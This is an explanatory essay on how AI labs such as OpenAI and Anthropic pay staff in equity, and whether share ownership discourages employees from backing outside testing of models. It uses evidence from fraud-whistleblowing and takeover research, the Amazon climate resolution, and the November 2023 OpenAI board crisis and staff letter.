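# Employee equity and independent scrutiny of AI labs

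## How AI labs pay staff in shares, and what counts as independent scrutiny

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pay many of their employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights whose value follows that of shares. They also face calls for independent scrutiny, which is examination by people who do not answer to a company's management, such as independent directors, outside testers, auditors or regulators. In external testing, one form of this scrutiny, an outside organisation tests a model, often before the company releases it.

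People who want more external testing often look to the labs' own employees to bring it about. They reason that managers have to listen to these employees, because few people know how to build a leading model and a lab cannot quickly replace those it loses. Many of these employees worry about the risks of what they build, so on this view they can make their employers accept outside testing even if no law requires it.

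Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, made the scholarly argument that AI workers have bargaining power. Belfield reviewed six years of campaigning by AI researchers and engineers and attributed their successes to a shared culture and to high demand for scarce talent. In the best-known success, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield also cites a small survey of British technology workers, in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeated the point about scarce talent and added that these workers change jobs easily.

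None of Belfield's cases involved testing models. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist from early 2025, extends the argument to testing, claiming that employees who act together can shape how their company evaluates its models. It cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number that has since grown. It also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because a lab's leaders control the budget, and when people resign in frustration, others take their place.

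The argument has other weak points. Belfield noted that technology workers mostly lack unions, that non-disclosure agreements keep them quiet even after they leave, and that universities were training more of them. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, predicts that the threat to quit will lose force as AI takes over more of the research, and that probably no one would organise a petition across companies about evaluation methods, which are harder to rally people around than weapons. The post also touches on another gap. The employees a lab most needs to keep are those who make its models more capable, and they may not be the ones who worry most. The argument works only if enough of them share those worries.

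The financial objection is that these employees own shares, and testing could make those shares worth less. A test that uncovers a dangerous ability may delay a product, put off customers or attract a regulator's attention, and investors would then pay less for the company.

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based compensation in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Brookings essay assumes that staff have less reason than their leaders to maximise the value of the stock. At OpenAI, direct holdings suggest the opposite, since Fore reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, owns no equity in the company. Fore attributes the size of the awards to rivals trying to hire the same people. The scarcity of these employees therefore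 gives them both power over a lab and a financial stake in its share price.

Belfield defines bargaining power in two parts: how much one side can make the other lose by refusing to agree, and how well it can avoid or absorb its own losses from refusing. Scarce skills help employees with the first part, while their equity stake might matter for the second. Belfield treats high pay in salary and stock as a sign of power, which it is, but stock that an employee would forfeit by quitting also increases what that employee stands to lose by refusing. The size of that increase depends on the terms of the grant.

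### One grant, from offer to sale

Companies give staff equity in several ways. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If that price is $10 and the share rises to $50, the holder can pay $10 for something worth $50. The option is not worth exercising while the share price is below $10. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually working for a set period. The employee pays nothing for it, and it has value as long as the share does.

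Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI gave employees its own instrument, the profit participation unit (PPU). Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, describes it as a right to a percentage of future profits without ownership of the company. Employees did not have to buy their PPUs, as they would have had to buy shares under an option. But if OpenAI never made a profit, a PPU would pay nothing, and its holder could get money for it only by selling it to someone more optimistic about future profits. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders own the same ordinary stock. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the change removed limits on what a holder could earn. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, describes the newer grants as RSUs.

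Vesting is the schedule by which employees come to own what the company has promised them. PPUs vested over four years, a quarter each year. Many companies add a "cliff", under which nothing vests until the employee has stayed a full year. Walker (2025) reported in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025, so new staff start to earn equity from their first day.

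A hypothetical engineer joins OpenAI in October 2022 with an offer of 20,000 PPUs. OpenAI values them at the price investors last paid employees for such units. If that price was $50, the offer is worth $1 million. Her first 5,000 units vest in October 2023, and by October 2024 she owns 10,000.

Two months later, in December 2024, the Japanese group SoftBank offered to buy units from OpenAI's staff at $210 each. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) describes the terms. (Goldman calls the units RSUs, while other accounts from that year describe PPUs.) Sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier, could sell at most $10 million worth each, and had until 24 December to decide. The engineer qualifies and sells her 10,000 vested units for $2.1 million before tax. Her other 10,000 are worth the same amount on paper,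 but she will own all of them only if she stays until October 2026. If she resigns in January 2025 because OpenAI has refused some outside test, she keeps the cash but gives up nearly all of those remaining units.

### Why a private company's shares are hard to sell

The engineer could not have sold whenever she liked. OpenAI (2025) warned would-be buyers that any transfer of its equity, including a pledge as security for a loan, is void without its written consent. The warning also covers indirect routes, such as a contract to hand over the proceeds later. US securities law restricts resale too, because an unlisted company has not made the public disclosures that protect ordinary buyers.

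That is why tender offers matter so much to staff. In these sales, investors or the company itself buy shares from employees at a set price while the company is still private. The company and the buyer agree on the price and the total, the company decides who may sell and how much, and employees then have a few weeks to choose. If they offer more shares than the buyer wants, some of them sell fewer than they offered. Goldman reports that current employees had priority in the SoftBank sale. Every eligible one could sell the full $10 million, while former employees were assured of selling only $2 million. OpenAI had adopted these gentler rules after criticism of earlier sales. According to Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, the limit had risen to $30 million a person by October 2025.

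Such sales were infrequent. Newsio reported that OpenAI had held three rounds by June 2024: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and one between November 2023 and March 2024. Anyone who missed the first had to wait nearly two years. According to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), these sales were the only way for shareholders to turn their shares into cash in the near future, because the company had no stock market listing in prospect and was too expensive for most would-be acquirers. Employees therefore have reason to care about anything that might delay or cancel the next round, and management decides whether to hold one.

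This applies much less to employees of Google and Meta. Shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so once an engineer's RSUs vest, she can sell them at the market price, except around financial results, when company rules may bar trading. She doesn't need her employer to arrange a buyer and can reinvest the money within days, though her unvested shares still tie her to the company. Both companies also earn most of their revenue from advertising, so one bad result for one model would probably move their share prices less than that of a company that sells little besides AI.

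A lab that lists its shares moves towards the Google and Meta arrangement, but with a delay, because insiders usually face a lock-up, a period after the listing when they may not sell. Anthropic said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its main class of stock had not previously had a public market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that an amended filing gave later dates on which more restricted shares might become eligible for resale.

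### Kinds of independent scrutiny

An employee who resists one kind of outside check may not object to another, because checks differ in what they can do to the company and whether its management can refuse them.

Board members with no financial stake in a company lose no money when they decide against its shareholders. Anthropic's filing describes a similar arrangement, in which trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its directors. This independence is limited, partly because of employees. Anthropic planned to issue staff other than its founders a class of stock with votes on a few matters but no financial rights, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.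 But the foundation held 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion, so a fall in the share price would reduce the foundation's wealth even if its directors own no shares.

External testing has less reach, because testers examine a model and report what they find but do not appoint or dismiss anyone. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on companies working voluntarily with outside evaluators. A company that can refuse a test can also negotiate how long the testers get and what they may publish. Employee pressure would matter most here, since someone inside the company has to want the test.

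A company cannot refuse an audit required by law. Listed companies, for example, must have their accounts audited every year, even if their managers dislike it. If a law required similar audits of AI models, staff would no longer need to persuade their employer to let auditors in, though they could still support or oppose the law.

Regulators are public officials with their own legal powers. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block the change. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) records one of the conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the financial interests of stockholders, who include employees who own stock.

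### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a company that could take investors' money, under terms that OpenAI (2019) published. Staff and investors could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company through a management company that the nonprofit owned, while employees and investors held their interests through a separate holding company, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. Microsoft had a minority interest. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the interests of staff and investors might conflict with the mission. Employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense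 of their own stake. *Non-profit motives* lists the board's six members in November 2023 as three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three independents (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). A majority of the board could add or remove directors, and the board answered to nobody else.

That month the board dismissed Altman, and most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credits that threat with ending the dispute. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Because the dispute concerned a board, it bears on external testing only by analogy.

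The 2023 letter shows that employees with scarce skills can force a lab to change course, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat outside testers. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the company's published terms allowed for a merger with another organisation that left investors with nothing. A tester can delay a release or embarrass the company, which might lower its share price but would seldom threaten all of the shares' value. An employee could sign the letter and still want outside testers to examine the next model.

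## Whether owning shares turns employees against outside checks: incentives and evidence from other companies

An outside test can lower the value of an employee's shares, but it can also prevent an accident that would have lowered it more. An employee who asks for the test may annoy the managers who decide what happens to her grant. A short calculation shows how much each of these effects might matter to her. It uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they are not estimates for any real lab.

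### The price effect and the forfeiture effect

Suppose an employee holds equity worth W. An outside test of the company's next model has a probability q of turning up something that costs the company a fraction d of its value, for instance by delaying the release. The test may also lead the company to fix a fault that would have caused an accident later. It therefore lowers, by an amount r, the probability of an accident that would destroy a fraction L of the company's value. The employee's expected gain or loss from the test is

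W(rL − qd)

This is the price effect, the gain or loss to an employee when scrutiny changes the value of the whole company. Here rL is the expected saving from avoided accidents, and qd is the expected cost of the test.

Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of her company's shares, and an outside test has a 20% chance of lowering the company's value by 5%, an expected loss of 1%. The test also makes an accident that would halve the company's value one percentage point less likely, which saves an expected 0.5%. On balance, the test lowers the expected value of her shares by 0.5%, or $25,000.

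She would lose that $25,000 if the test went ahead, but signing a petition would not by itself make that happen. If signing raises the chance of the test by 0.1 percentage points, her expected loss from signing is $25.

The engineer could also lose her own equity. The forfeiture effect is the loss that falls on one employee after dissent or departure, because the company cancels her equity or bars her from selling it, or because she leaves before it vests. Suppose $2 million of the engineer's equity is unvested and signing carries a 2% risk of losing it. Her expected loss is $40,000, which is 1,600 times the $25 price effect of her signature. A one-in-80,000 risk of losing the unvested equity would match that price effect. The actual risk depends on the contract and the managers, and OpenAI's exit agreements for a time put even vested units in doubt.

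The two amounts differ so much because everyone who owns shares bears the price effect, whether or not they signed. Keeping quiet or campaigning against the test would save the engineer almost nothing, so the price effect gives most employees a mild preference against the test and very little reason to act on it. People with more influence are a partial exception. If a head of research could shift the decision by ten percentage points, speaking up would cost $2,500 on the same $5 million holding, and a head of research probably holds a good deal more. A mass threat to leave also has more influence than the same signatures would have separately, since each one makes staying less attractive to everyone else.

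The threat of forfeiting shares hangs over employees who defy management, whether management supports or opposes outside scrutiny. An engineer risks nothing by asking for outside testers at a lab whose leaders welcome them. But employees seldom need to ask for something their managers already want, so in practice the risk falls mostly on those who ask for more scrutiny.

Whether the engineer loses money overall depends on how likely and how costly accidents are. With the other numbers unchanged, she comes out ahead if the test cuts the chance of an accident by more than two percentage points, and she gains $25,000 if it cuts the chance by three. If the accident would wipe out the company instead of halving its value, she breaks even at one point. Two engineers with identical holdings could therefore disagree about whether a test is good for their shares because one thinks accidents are more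 likely.

Some evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests that r is not zero when employees help to bring inspectors in. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that after the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, issued press releases, tips from employees at nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. The additional tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. The increase in tips was larger in counties with stronger protections for employees, as one would expect if fear of losing something keeps people quiet. Safety inspectors, though, have legal authority and look for hazards that people already understand. A voluntary test of an AI model has these advantages to a lesser degree, so its r may be smaller.

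The kind of equity matters too. Suppose the shares trade at $50 and an employee has options to buy them at $45, so each option is worth $5 if she uses it today. A 5% fall in the share price takes away $2.50, half of the option's value. An accident that halves the share price takes away all $5, but no more, because an option cannot be worth less than zero. In the model, d becomes 0.5 and L becomes 1, so the test costs her 9% of her holding, compared with 0.5% for the shareholder. Even if the test cut the chance of an accident by three points, which would put the shareholder ahead, she would still lose 7%.

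*Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (Bova, Kolev and colleagues, 2015) found that companies take less risk where ordinary employees hold more stock. Earlier work had linked executives' options with more risk. These are correlations, and cautious people may prefer to work at cautious companies. Still, OpenAI's newer grants are restricted stock units, which makes its staff more like the employees with stock than the executives with options.

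### What the calculation leaves out

The model includes only the effect of an accident on the engineer's shares, but many employees who want outside testing are worried about the people an accident would hurt. Her signature raises the chance of the test by 0.1 percentage points, and the test cuts the chance of an accident by one point, so signing makes an accident less likely by one in 100,000. To accept an expected loss of $40,000 for that, she would have to value avoiding the accident at $4 billion. That would be absurd for an accident that only embarrassed the company, but for one that killed 400 people it is $10 million a life, roughly the figure US government agencies use when they assess safety rules. An employee who takes large accidents seriously could therefore sign against her own financial interest without being irrational or unusually selfless.

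Employees have more financial reason to dislike a test if they will sell their shares soon, because a bad result lowers the price at once, while the accident that the test prevents might not have happened for years. If the engineer is about to sell all her shares, the buyer would bear the loss from an accident next year, so rL drops out of her calculation and her expected loss doubles to $50,000. If she is about to sell half, it is $37,500. Someone who cannot sell for years bears the losses from accidents as well as from tests. At a lab that holds occasional tender offers, staff would have the strongest financial reason to dislike a test in the weeks before a sale, especially if a bad result might cancel the sale.

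The model also treats the probabilities as known, but the engineer has to guess them, and owning shares may affect her guesses. Psychologists call the tendency to reach the conclusion one would like to be true motivated reasoning. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, cites earlier research in which people who benefited from an immoral act found it easier to tolerate. This bias need not be smaller just because one signature has little effect. An expected loss of $25 is too small to change what anyone signs, but $5 million of the engineer's wealth depends on the company's success, and she loses nothing by believing that accidents are unlikely. If that belief lowers her estimate of r from three points to one, she will also conclude that the test is bad for shareholders.

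A candidate who expects a lab's shares to soar is more likely than a doubter to accept an offer that includes them. The economists Bergman and Jenter found that companies grant options widely when their employees are likely to be too optimistic about the stock. A lab that pays in equity may therefore attract many people who already believed in it, and their opposition to a test would be easy to mistake for an effect of ownership. Weltmann, Blasi and Kruse (2015) tried to address this problem in *Does Employee Ownership Affect Attitudes and Behaviors?* by separating stock that employees had bought from stock that their company had given them. They still could not firmly distinguish selection from causation, because they had observed each employee only once.

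### Stock options and silence about fraud

Much of the relevant evidence from other industries concerns accounting fraud, where an employee has to decide whether to expose something that would lower the share price.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misreport their finances grant more stock options to ordinary staff. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain while the misreporting continues. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the sample was 784 cases at 663 companies whose shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The comparison group was every other company in a large database of executive pay.

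According to the trade publication CFO, the accused companies granted rank-and-file employees options worth an average of 2.49% of all outstanding shares during the alleged misreporting, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted 1.37%, compared with 2.44% at those where nobody did. Call and colleagues also found that companies granted more options while they were misreporting than they did in other years. They concluded that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing.

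These findings are correlations, even though the researchers chose their comparisons carefully. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Sloan called the evidence largely circumstantial and in several respects puzzling. One puzzle, given the arithmetic above, is why a large company would give options to everyone when perhaps only a few dozen people know about a fraud, since that is an expensive way to keep them quiet. Companies with inflated share prices may also grant options because they are a cheap way to pay staff, rather than to silence anybody.

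Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies increased ordinary employees' options, they also did more to make their reported earnings look better, mostly through business decisions rather than bookkeeping. Neither overvalued shares nor a shortage of cash explained the link. It was weaker where companies faced closer monitoring, so outside checks may reduce any effect the options have.

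Even if options do keep people quiet about fraud, the effect on the share price should matter much less to someone who signs a petition for model testing than to a whistleblower. A person who exposes a fraud can bring down the share price alone, whereas the engineer in the example moved the outcome by a tenth of a percentage point.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the disclosure. In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10%, the US financial regulator 7% and shareholders only 3%.

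Dyck and colleagues also checked whether employees with larger option holdings behaved more like investors with money at risk. Their results did not change when they singled out the top quarter of companies, where the average holding was above $6,699 per employee. But employees would have had far more reason to worry about losing their jobs than about losing $6,699. OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was more than 200 times that amount, and a 20% fall would take $300,000 off a single year's award. The study is therefore a poor guide to the price effect at an AI lab, where it could be much stronger.

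Evidence from other companies indicates what employees risk by dissenting. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for a man who reported misconduct at Xerox predicted that he would "never get a job in Corporate America again". AI researchers are in a stronger position because rival labs compete to hire them. If they leave over a dissent, they will probably lose more in unvested equity than in future wages.

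A reward can lead employees to report fraud despite what they stand to lose. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for heavy regulation and company hierarchy, though it could still have other causes. People also seem to talk more once they have left. *When Employees Speak Up*, a paper on shareholder lawsuits over fraud, notes that confidential witnesses are mostly former employees, although this may be because lawyers find them easier to approach.

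### Experiments with vesting dates

Experiments separate cause from correlation better, but they measure what people say they would do. Scheetz and colleagues recruited 211 people who had received stock options, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager, paid largely in options, who discovers that a division manager is inflating profits by recording expenses as assets. The researchers varied whether the first quarter of the options would vest the next day or in four years, and whether the options were worth anything at the current share price. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

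Participants whose scenario gave them options were most willing, at 6.04, when the options were valuable and about to vest, the opposite of what one would expect if a coming payday kept people quiet. But the averages were all close together. A separate group without options in their scenario scored 5.85, compared with 5.69 for all option holders, a gap that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the comparison group had also held options at some point, which further weakens the comparison.

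Participants whose options were about to vest could also protect themselves by selling. When Scheetz and colleagues asked what they would do with their stock on discovering the fraud, 65% said they would sell it, and most of those asked knew that this was insider trading. People who can sell before the price falls have less reason to fear the fall. Employees of a private lab usually cannot, because the company decides when sales take place, so they would bear the whole loss. The hotline in the experiment was also anonymous, which removes most of the forfeiture effect, whereas employees who put their names on an open letter can be identified.

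Restricted stock is closer to what AI labs grant, and findings on its effects depend on the setting. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment in which managers with restricted stock were more likely to report wrongdoing than those with unrestricted stock when a large reward was on offer. Without the reward, restricted stock could weaken reporting. An engineer who asks for an outside test will normally get no reward, because the large US payments go to people who report violations of the law, and a lab can legally decline a voluntary test.

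Scheetz (2021), in *Restricted Stock is on the Rise*, found that people in public companies were more willing to report misconduct when their vesting date was further away, while people in private companies were less willing. The private-company result fits the forfeiture effect, since a distant vesting date leaves more time in which to lose the grant, and it is closer to the situation of OpenAI's staff. But Scheetz asked about reporting misconduct, and an engineer who wants an outside test may not think anyone at the lab has done anything wrong.

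### Why employees side with managers against a takeover

Employees have also used shares to protect their managers from outsiders. In a hostile takeover, an investor buys control of a company against its managers' wishes, often believing it could be run more profitably. The threat of a takeover disciplines managers much as a strict board would. Employees who help defeat a takeover weaken this outside check, so it matters whether they do so because of their shares.

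*Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) presents a mathematical model of the alliance between managers and employees against takeovers. A manager who owns little of the company bears little of the cost of high wages and prefers to avoid effort and conflict, so he pays his staff well and doesn't supervise them closely. Employees therefore prefer him to a buyer with a controlling stake, who would bear much more of the wage bill, pay less and supervise more closely.

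Employees can use their shares to resist a takeover that would cut their pay. Suppose the takeover would cut each employee's pay by $10,000, and employees together own 10% of the company. The savings go to the shareholders, so each employee gets $1,000 back through their shares and ends up $9,000 worse off. Employees will sell to the buyer only for a premium that covers the whole pay cut, which is $10,000 each for shares that the takeover makes only $1,000 more valuable. If the buyer cannot get control without those shares, the takeover is no longer profitable.

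In this model, employees resist the takeover despite the price effect because they want to protect their pay, and their shares give them the means to resist. Employees without shares can also resist. Pagano and Volpin describe how unions joined politicians and the media in protests against a hostile bid for the German steelmaker Thyssen in 1997, after which the bidder withdrew and negotiated a friendly deal.

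Statistical studies link employee ownership to fewer takeovers. Pagano and Volpin cite an estimate by Rauh that each additional percent of a company owned by employees lowers the chance of a takeover by up to two percentage points. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* examines companies whose managers had bought other firms to enlarge their own empires. Those with a large block of employee-owned shares were less likely to receive a takeover bid in the following three years.

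Correlations like these are hard to interpret because managers may give staff shares out of fear of a takeover. The classic case is the camera maker Polaroid, which adopted an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds company shares on behalf of staff, in July 1988. Shamrock Holdings, an investment group that was trying to buy Polaroid, sued to have the plan struck down. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Polaroid's Rush on ESOP Illegal, Shamrock Claims*, Shamrock argued that Polaroid's own documents showed the company hurrying to set up the plan before a "raider surfaces". Polaroid replied that it had been working on the plan before Shamrock appeared.

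The plan gave employees about 14% of the shares. Under a 1987 Delaware statute, a hostile bidder that bought more than 15% of a company generally had to wait three years to complete the takeover, unless it acquired 85% of the shares. With 14% in the employees' plan, Shamrock would have needed almost every other shareholder to sell.

Berger (1989), the Delaware judge in *Shamrock Holdings, Inc. v. Polaroid Corporation*, upheld the plan in January. In a later opinion Berger repeated that it was "fundamentally fair", even though Polaroid had adopted and enlarged it partly as a takeover defence. A ruling in March allowed Polaroid to buy back $1.1 billion of its stock. The Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid Wins Court Round* reported that the plan and the buyback together would put about 30% of the company under Polaroid's control.

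The case is good evidence of what managers expected from employees with shares, but weaker evidence of what the employees wanted, because the lawsuit was about the managers' decision to set up the plan.

A takeover puts new people in charge, so its closest parallel at an AI lab is the 2023 dispute over OpenAI's board, not external testing. OpenAI fits one condition of Pagano and Volpin's model, since its chief executive has no equity and it pays staff very generously, but competition for staff explains that pay at least as well. If their account is right, one should ask what employees expected to lose personally under new leadership before asking what would happen to the company's value.

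### Employee ownership, disclosure and the Amazon climate resolution

Owning shares can also go with more openness. Managers have a reason to hide good financial news from employees who bargain hard, because those employees will ask for more if they know the company is rich. Bova, Dou and Hope (2015), in *Employee Ownership and Firm Disclosure*, argue that share ownership weakens this reason, because an employee who owns part of the company loses some of what she gains by pushing wages up. Managers then have less to fear from telling the market how the company is doing. Their evidence was consistent with this argument.

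NCEO's *Corporate Disclosure by Publicly Traded ESOP Companies* summarises research by Bova on 279 public companies. Employee share plans were associated with more and better disclosure in companies with unions, but had no measurable effect in those without. AI labs look more like the companies without unions, although a researcher whom several rivals want to hire may bargain as hard alone as a union does for its members. A larger limitation is that the research concerns information for investors, and a lab could publish excellent accounts while withholding an alarming test result.

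In late 2018, a group of Amazon employees used shares they had received as part of their pay to file a shareholder resolution demanding disclosure on climate change. EcoWatch reports that the resolution asked Amazon for a public plan for dealing with extreme weather and giving up fossil fuels, and that more than 7,600 employees backed it in an open letter. Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services, two of the largest firms that advise investors on how to vote, supported the resolution, but Amazon's management opposed it.

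Amazon's shareholders voted down the climate resolution in May 2019. By GeekWire's count, no shareholder resolution at the meeting won more than 35% of the vote. The campaign may still have had an effect. Two months after the filing, Amazon announced that it would eliminate the carbon output of half its deliveries by 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon shareholders vote down facial recognition, climate change proposals* (2019). Weston Fribley, an engineer who helped to organise the resolution, had "no doubt that was because of us". The timing supports him, but Amazon may have been planning the announcement anyway. The company said it was already doing what the resolution asked (CNN, 2019).

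The episode shows that owning shares does not by itself turn employees against demands that might cost the company money. The organisers gave moral reasons, and one told BuzzFeed News that she could not look her son in the eye and say that Amazon was doing enough. The number of signatories probably helped too, because a company can punish five petitioners much more easily than 7,600. If having that many signatories cut the risk of forfeiture in the earlier example from 2% to 0.02%, the engineer's expected loss would fall from $40,000 to $400.

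The Amazon employees asked for a climate plan, not outside inspectors, and such a plan was unlikely to delay the company's main products. As holders of ordinary shares in a listed company, they could also put a proposal to a vote of all shareholders over management's objections, a right that staff at AI labs mostly lack.

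## The letter of November 2023 and the share sale at stake

Unlike Amazon's employees, OpenAI's had no shareholder vote to turn to when the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Almost all of them threatened to leave instead. Many were only weeks away from a chance to sell some of their shares.

Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm founded by Joshua Kushner, was leading that sale, a tender offer to staff. Beltran (2023) reports in *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* that Thrive had put nearly $130 million into OpenAI earlier in the year, at a valuation of $29 billion. The price it offered employees in October implied a valuation of $86 billion. Units worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would sell for nearly $3 million.

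The buyers planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, according to The Information. That would have averaged about $1.3 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees if they had been the only sellers, but other investors could sell too. SemiAnalysis estimated in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* that key employees held units worth more than $10 million at the sale price. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December. The investors had not yet wired any money.

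### Friday to Sunday: the dismissal and the first talks

In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that Friday, the board said it had dismissed Altman because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. It gave no other reason and no examples. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay as an employee, but he resigned within hours and three senior researchers followed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

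The three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, held no equity in OpenAI. They needed a fourth vote for a majority of the six-member board, and it came from Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

A fuller account of the board's reasons emerged in May 2026, when a jury heard a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) describes a report Sutskever wrote at the other directors' request, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions unsuited to developing AI safely. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that Altman had resisted oversight and that senior managers had also raised concerns about him. The directors left these details out of their announcement. Meanwhile, according to The Mendocino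 Voice (2026), McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

Investors began to press for Altman's return well before the staff wrote their letter. By Saturday he was negotiating with the board. Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) attributed much of the push to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, with support from other backers and from employees. One of those backers was Thrive, whose founder, Kushner, was the first person OpenAI's chief operating officer called after the dismissal. Beltran reports that the two spoke around the clock for the next five days.

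The prospects of the share sale changed with these talks. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night the outlet updated its story to report that the sale appeared safe because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

The talks failed on Sunday. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, which carries a Bloomberg report, Murati told a director that she planned to rehire both men, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear. Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Soon afterwards Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

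When the staff issued their ultimatum, Shear had already promised to hire an independent investigator to examine the dismissal.

### The letter and its signatures

Staff released the letter on Monday 20 November. Askhoma's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a copy of a WIRED article, reproduces the text. The signers complained mostly about the board's conduct. They wrote that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

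The employees who signed the letter demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. They suggested Bret Taylor, a technology executive with close ties to Altman, and Will Hurd, a politician who had served on the board before. They did not mention the share sale or ask OpenAI to abolish the nonprofit's control over the company.

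The signers threatened to join Altman at Microsoft if the board refused, and said Microsoft had promised positions for everyone. Their wording left some room for retreat, since they wrote that they "may choose to resign", but they added that they would do so imminently unless the board met their demands. Nobody who signed had to hand in notice. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider interview in which a former employee later called the threat "sort of a bluff".

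Shontell, the editor of Fortune, wrote on the Monday that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. She named neither the firm nor her source, so this is weak evidence that an investor helped write the staff's protest.

Reports differ on the number of signatures mainly because journalists counted at different hours. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* put the first figure at nearly 500, and the journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505 out of 700, which Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quoted. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded more than 650 at 11:45 that morning and more than 700 at 2:11 pm. WIRED counted 738 by 5:10 pm Eastern time. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, gave 743,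 according to The Financial Gazette. The highest figure, 747 by the end of Monday, comes from *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

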